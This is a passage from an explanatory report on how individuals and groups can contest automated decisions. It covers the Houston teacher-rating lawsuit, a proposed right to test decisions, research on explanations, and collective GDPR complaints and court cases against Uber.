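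Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test scores grew, using software from SAS. In 2012 it made low ratings a reason not to renew a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept its algorithms secret even from the district, which did not check the ratings. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the ratings, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would. The district also told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's rating without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's.

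In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this violated their right to a fair procedure. It followed an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested because they no longer existed. The district argued that the teachers had no right to SAS's trade secrets. The court replied that if secret algorithms made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to overturn the policy while keeping the secrets protected.

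The teachers lost their other main argument, that the ratings were an irrational way to measure good teaching. The court held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". It treated whether SAS had calculated a rating correctly as a separate question from whether the rating measured anything useful. Similarly, the refused applicant can prove that a missed payment was recorded in error, but it is much harder to prove that years at an address should not count.

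The case never went to trial. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* reported a settlement in October 2017. According to the teachers' union AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over ratings that the teachers could not independently test, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

Loomis could check his own answers, while each Houston teacher's rating depended on the results of other teachers' students. The Wisconsin court also accepted that the score had not decided the sentence, whereas the Houston court had evidence that the district had built a dismissal policy around its ratings. A challenger should therefore look for internal targets or policies that show how much a score actually affects decisions. Neither case gives the applicant a claim against a private lender, because the constitutional right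 to due process protects people only against the government.

### What the 168 cases can support

Stewart's survey includes 120 disputes that had ended. Challengers had some access to evidence in 109 of them and succeeded in 101. They had no access in the other 11 and succeeded in one, in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment benefits system in 2021 after a public outcry.

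Much of this difference probably comes from which cases reach court and stay there. Lawyers turn down clients whose claims they cannot prove. People who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their cases, which makes access look more successful than it is. Stewart discusses both effects and does not claim that access caused the wins.

Stewart's classification of borderline cases is another problem. A challenger who could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, counted as having partial access, while one who could say only that the system was biased counted as having none. People with specific claims are more likely to win anyway, so this rule builds part of the result into the definition of access. Stewart rechecked 50 of the cases after two weeks and gave the same answer on access in 47, but a second researcher might have classified them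 differently.

Some of the paper's classifications are doubtful. It counts Loomis as having had no access, although he saw his scores and the answers behind them. Its case list also contains 13 failures without access, not 10. The extra three appear to be the disputes involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, which the text describes as cases where challengers had evidence and still lost. Using the list would change the success rate without access to 1 in 14, which makes little practical difference.

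Three of the cases that failed without access were brought by Uber and Lyft drivers and ended because of arbitration. Evidence about the algorithm would probably not have kept those cases in court. The successes include cases brought by regulators, who can demand documents that an applicant cannot, and even the New York comptroller's review of how the city enforced its hiring-audit law.

Access to evidence is not always enough to win. Stewart reports six cases against online platforms in which challengers had full access but lost because US law shields platforms from many claims over content that users post. The survey is good evidence that people who cannot check anything rarely win, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much the refused applicant's chances would improve if she obtained the lender's records.

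### A right to test the decision

Stewart proposes that people should be able to test a decision without suing. The refused applicant would have 30 days to request access, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her application. The lender would return a score for each, with a margin of uncertainty and her rank among applicants, but would not reveal the model. The lender would have to use the version of the model that made the original decision. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would be in her favour.

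She could appeal if a change that should not matter did any of the following:

- reversed the decision;
- moved her by more than 15 percentile points;
- moved her by more than 5 percentile points when she was already close to the pass mark;
- formed part of a pattern of at least three results consistent with known discrimination.

The lender would then have to justify the difference to an independent adjudicator. A successful test would not reverse the refusal automatically.

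In Stewart's example, Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, scores 0.42 in an automated hiring screen that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, which is strong evidence that the system responds to her apparent age. She also replaces two older technologies on her CV with newer ones and scores 0.69, but that is much weaker evidence because the employer may need the newer skills. Stewart accepts that someone will have to judge which changes should not matter.

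The hypothetical applicant could use the test to confirm the effect of the missed payment. She could also find that six years at her address would have given her 41. But the second result would be grounds for appeal only if length of residence should not matter, which she and the lender dispute. The proposed right is therefore most useful for finding wrong data and hidden discrimination, and much less useful to someone who objects to a rule the lender openly defends.

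Companies may object that applicants could copy or game the model. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1 per cent of the possibilities in a typical system. Stewart would also let only licensed representatives test fraud checks. The reply is convincing for complicated models, but not for one as simple as the invented rule, which anyone could work out from a few scores.

Stewart suggests surprise tests by regulators, and penalties like those for cheating on vehicle emissions tests, to stop companies from treating test queries more favourably than real applications. The proposed limit of 15 percentile points is largely a judgement, supported by informal tests of how much scores vary by chance, so regulators would need to set their own limits for each kind of decision.

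People with time and technical knowledge would also benefit most from testing. To reduce this disparity, Stewart recommends standard sets of 10 to 15 tests that run on request, reports in plain language, and publicly funded help. To gauge the cost, Stewart points to the United States, where 200 million consumers file about 8 million credit-report disputes a year. But many more people might use testing if it were as easy as requesting a report.

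### Do explanations help people appeal?

An explanation could help the applicant find an error or persuade her that there is no point in looking for one. In a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, gives the results on seven-point scales.

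| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The press release presents this as good news for courts that want people to regard their decisions as legitimate. That is reasonable if the decisions are right, but the same effect could leave wrong decisions uncorrected. The reported results do not distinguish between right and wrong decisions. They also measure what people said they would do about an imaginary case, and someone facing a real loss might appeal whatever the explanation said.

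Feeling treated with respect accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. A courteous but inaccurate explanation might therefore reassure people almost as well as an accurate one, although the study did not test this.

Other studies also find that explanations affect how people feel about a decision, but it is less clear which kind works. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which people found decisions fairer when they received clear, individual reasons, whether a human or a machine had decided. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) describes inconsistent findings on explanations that compare a decision with its alternatives or select only the most relevant facts. It also notes that detailed explanations made people rely too much on AI in some studies and reduced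 their trust in other studies.

None of these results shows whether explanations help people tell a wrong decision from a right one. To find out, researchers could give some participants a refusal based on a false record and others a refusal based on a true one, then compare how many in each group appeal. A useful explanation would increase appeals more in the first group than in the second. For the invented lender, a useful explanation would probably be a letter listing the recorded missed payment and its date, so the applicant can check it against her bank statement.

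## Complaints by groups and affected communities

Suppose the refused applicant proves that she made the payment the lender recorded as missed. The lender can correct the entry, apologise and treat the error as a one-off. She then compares letters with five neighbours whom the same lender refused. Four of them also have a missed payment dated 1 May 2026, a Friday and a public holiday. She and those four use the same bank, which processed that day's transfers on the Monday. The lender's software apparently counts late payments as missed even when the banks were closed.

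The error now looks like a fault in the system, so it needs a different remedy. The lender should have approved everyone with that false entry who scored between 25 and 39, whether or not they complained.

In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US government lawsuit over its hiring software (Rana, 2026, *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences*). The government alleged that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and the case involved more than 200 qualified applicants. A 57-year-old woman could not have learned this from her own rejection, but applicants of all ages could easily have spotted the two cut-offs by comparing their results.

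### Pooling access requests

A group can assemble its own records because the GDPR lets each member demand a copy of their data. Members should ask the same questions about the same period, and one person should put the answers in a table showing the date, score, stated reason and data source. The refused neighbours would need only a few rows to see that 1 May mattered.

Companies may object to people using their access rights collectively. When drivers from the UK and Portugal took Uber to court in Amsterdam, Uber argued that their collective requests abused data protection law. The district court rejected that argument in 2021 and confirmed that unions and other third parties could set up a data trust for gig workers, according to TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*. The drivers' union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), then urged workers to join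 a group request through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. The objection could return in the EU if the pending bill to narrow GDPR access rights becomes law.

The Uber requests eventually led to a large audit, which Binns, Stein and colleagues conducted with Worker Info Exchange and reported in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025). Uber used to keep a fixed share of each UK fare, most recently 25 per cent. In February 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. Drivers could no longer see the fare, and Uber banned them from asking passengers about it. One driver had learned that a passenger paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32, but a single trip is weak evidence of Uber's usual share.

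The researchers used data from 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver authorised Worker Info Exchange to request their data from Uber, which typically returned 40 to 45 files per person. The files had no common trip number, so the researchers matched fares to payments by time. They also held a session with 15 drivers, whose concerns about pay, waiting time and Uber's share shaped the audit.

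Uber had said that its average share was stable, and the audit confirmed that the mean was still 25 per cent. But the median had risen from 25 to 29 per cent. For example, if Uber kept 29 per cent from four drivers and 9 per cent from a fifth, the median would be 29 per cent but the mean would still be 25. Uber also tended to take a larger share of more expensive trips, and sometimes took more than half.

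Drivers' average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for jobs, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation. Without waiting time, it fell only from £37.01 to £35.91, so longer waits explain much of the drop. Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers may have had more problems with Uber than other drivers did, and that changes in demand or the number of drivers could have affected pay. The evidence on Uber's share is therefore stronger than the evidence that dynamic pricing lowered earnings.

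Their claim that pay became unpredictable is weaker still. They report that models trained on trips from before 2022 consistently failed to predict pay in 2023 and 2024. But in their own results, a model trained on 2017 trips explained 79 per cent of the variation in pay in 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips explained 83 per cent in 2024. Models trained on some other years did worse than guessing the average. These erratic results may reflect the models or changes in Uber's data files more than its prices.

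### Who chooses the question

Outside researchers often decide what a community audit examines and how. *FairFare* (2025) notes this criticism and describes an attempt to avoid the problem. Its researchers worked for 18 months with a Colorado labour union that was preparing to support two bills on ride-hailing and delivery work. The union knew which evidence legislators needed and when. The researchers and the union designed a tool that collects drivers' trip data to estimate the platform's share of fares. Binns and colleagues report that the project influenced a Colorado law requiring platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a ride before they accept it.

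A community can also audit a system without collecting any records. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at the AI conference EurIPS 2025 where 16 queer community members examined four case studies. They used worksheets to sort harms into four types (content, conduct, contact and contract) and traced each harm to a stage in the system's development. The paper concludes that such audits reveal identity-specific harms that overall measures may miss. For example, if a form offers only two genders, an accuracy figure for men and women will not reveal the problem.

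This method works well for finding out what to measure, but it cannot establish how often a harm occurs. Sixteen people at an AI conference may also have different concerns from queer people who have never worked with these systems. A group that suspects a lender could start with a similar workshop, then use access requests to check the suspicions raised there.

### Finding a representative and a regulator

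Under Article 80 of the GDPR, people can authorise an organisation to complain to a supervisory authority or go to court on their behalf. The organisation must be a non-profit with public-interest aims and be active in protecting people's data rights. A tenants' association might not meet the last condition, so a digital rights or consumer organisation that does would be a safer choice.

Member states may also let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. This helps when people are afraid to give their names, but the organisation cannot then claim compensation for them.

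| Route | Who may use it | What must follow | What the group may get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR complaint with authorisation | A qualifying non-profit acting for named people | The authority investigates as far as appropriate and reports progress and the outcome | Corrective orders and fines |
| GDPR complaint without authorisation | The same kind of non-profit, if national law allows it | The authority handles the complaint | Corrective orders and fines |
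| AI Act Article 85 | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach | The authority takes the complaint into account | Possibly an investigation |
| Dutch collective action | A foundation or association acting for people with similar interests | The court decides the claims | Orders to stop, declarations and compensation |

A group can normally send a GDPR complaint to the authority where its members live or work, even if the company is based elsewhere in the EU. The authority where the company has its main establishment usually leads the investigation. If the responsible authority does not deal with the complaint, or does not update the complainants for three months, the complainants can go to court.

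More people can complain under Article 85 of the AI Act, but it guarantees them less. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that a complainant needs no specific interest, so the tenants' association could complain in its own name. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the market surveillance authority must take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures. The article does not require it to investigate every complaint or tell the complainant what it decided.

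The rules for high-risk systems have been delayed, so a complaint about a credit score also has little basis in the AI Act before December 2027. The neighbours should therefore complain under the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate, and use Article 85 of the AI Act later if the lender breaks a duty that applies by then.

### From 171 drivers to an €825 million fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained about Uber to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, had helped drivers seek data about the decisions affecting their work. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so CNIL passed the case to the Dutch authority, which began investigating in April 2021.

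The same complaint led to three fines. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists a fine of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and one of €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber a further €824,990,000.

The third fine concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation could become permanent. The authority found that Uber had made these decisions without human involvement and had not told drivers enough about them. It also said Uber had since stopped the violations.

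Uber disputes much of this and has appealed, so the fine is not final. It told Reuters that the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

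That number deserves some weight, but it covers only one year and one reason for deactivation. It leaves out everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total. The authority also scales fines to a company's size. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, which made the maximum fine roughly €1.78 billion. Uber's logs should help the court settle the factual question of whether software alone permanently deactivated drivers.

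The drivers waited about six years for this decision. Their complaint still probably achieved far more than 171 separate requests for an explanation would have, because it gave the authority a reason to examine how Uber treated drivers in general. But the fine goes to the Dutch state, and the drivers who lost income receive none of it.

### The drivers' court cases in Amsterdam

Other drivers went directly to court with the help of Worker Info Exchange. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that four drivers challenged deactivations by Uber, six wanted data from Uber, and three wanted data from Ola, another ride-hailing company.

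The deactivation case depended on human review. Uber said that its software detected possible fraud and that two employees then made the decision. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, three of the four drivers won because Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had given the drivers a chance to respond. The fourth lost because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, a difference that was easy to see because the court heard the cases together.

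The court also ordered the companies to explain several of their automated systems, including Uber's methods for setting prices and assigning rides. An explanation had to include the factors in a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", and let the driver understand the reasons for the decision. The court held that trade secrets did not justify withholding everything, as the CJEU would two years later.

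Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, calls the rulings a partial victory because the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. He preferred the broader reading by Austria's data protection authority, which granted a request even though the decision was not fully automated. His concern is reasonable, because a platform could escape the duty to explain by adding meaningful human review.

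In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers the explanation the appeal court had ordered. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* says that Uber had supplied only further details of the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as little more than symbolic. The penalties had reached €584,000 and were growing by €4,000 a day. A group that goes to court should ask for daily penalties from the start, because otherwise a company may find it cheaper to keep arguing.

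These cases produced results sooner than the regulator did, but the orders covered only the drivers who had sued. Uber stressed that the rulings concerned a few specific drivers.

### A remedy for everyone affected

A complaint should state what the company must do for people who never joined the complaint. The neighbours could ask the authority to order the lender to correct every false entry dated 1 May. They could also ask the lender to rerun the applications it refused, write to the people who should have passed, and tell any credit bureau that received the wrong data. If they ask the lender to correct only their own records, it can comply without fixing the fault.

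Compensation usually requires a court. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action for drivers, and a foundation set up by Worker Info Exchange has brought a collective case in Amsterdam over pay and the allocation of rides. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, defines the group as everyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in any of seven countries, including the UK, France and the Netherlands. The foundation asks the court to make Uber stop the practices it considers unlawful, delete the data used in its pricing models and compensate the drivers.

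The foundation's loss estimate also relies on access requests. Its economic consultants calculated that 48 per cent of drivers in the Dutch data earned less per hour because of Uber's automated decisions, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the UK data, 66.7 per cent lost an average of £5,337. These figures are preliminary and come from one side of a lawsuit. They also omit what other drivers may have gained, so the average loss can't be applied to all drivers.

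### What a group complaint costs

Pooling data takes a great deal of work, much of it unpaid. Binns and colleagues, who worked with Worker Info Exchange for two years, warn that getting Uber and other platforms to answer often required complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. Drivers also have to give up time they could spend earning. A commercial backer can cover legal costs, and Litigation Finance Insider reports that Innsworth Capital has agreed to do so in the pay case. Such backers normally expect a share of any award, so before signing, members should find out how large that share is and who can accept a settlement.

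A shared file can also expose the people whose data it contains. Some drivers' records covered nearly a decade of trips. Worker Info Exchange cleaned the original files on an office laptop that only one senior employee could use, and the researchers received a version without names or email addresses. More simply, the neighbours could share only the date of the missed payment, the bank and the lender's decision, because they don't need to know each other's incomes to find the fault.

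Deciding who speaks for the group is harder, because its members may want different things. In the 2025 audit, 21 of the 114 drivers earned more per hour after dynamic pricing began, and more than half of the drivers in the foundation's Dutch data did not lose out. Some of these drivers may not want the court to stop the current system. An organisation should tell members what remedy it will request, publish any disagreement and let people leave.

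Deb Raji, who proposed a national board to oversee AI auditors, also wants "qualified representatives" to act for affected communities. According to Stanford HAI, they should be able to ask questions about a system, collect evidence and try to stop its inappropriate use, and they should be protected from retaliation. Under her plan, certified auditors would get company data through a regulator. A representative with the same access could see every missed payment the lender recorded on 1 May, while the neighbours can obtain only their own records.

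It is difficult to decide who is qualified to represent affected people, because strict requirements could shut out small groups, as with accreditation for auditors. It would be better to require representatives to have a mandate from those people and a duty of confidentiality, and to let them hire a technical expert.

Companies and public bodies sometimes offer to consult a community instead of giving its representative access. Consultation can be useful before anyone builds a system, but it changes little if the organisation has already decided what to do. One driver in the Uber audit said drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". Before the neighbours join a lender's advisory panel, they should ask which decisions are still open, what data they will see and when the lender will answer their recommendations in writing. They should also keep their right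 to complain, and file before any deadline, even if the panel is still meeting.
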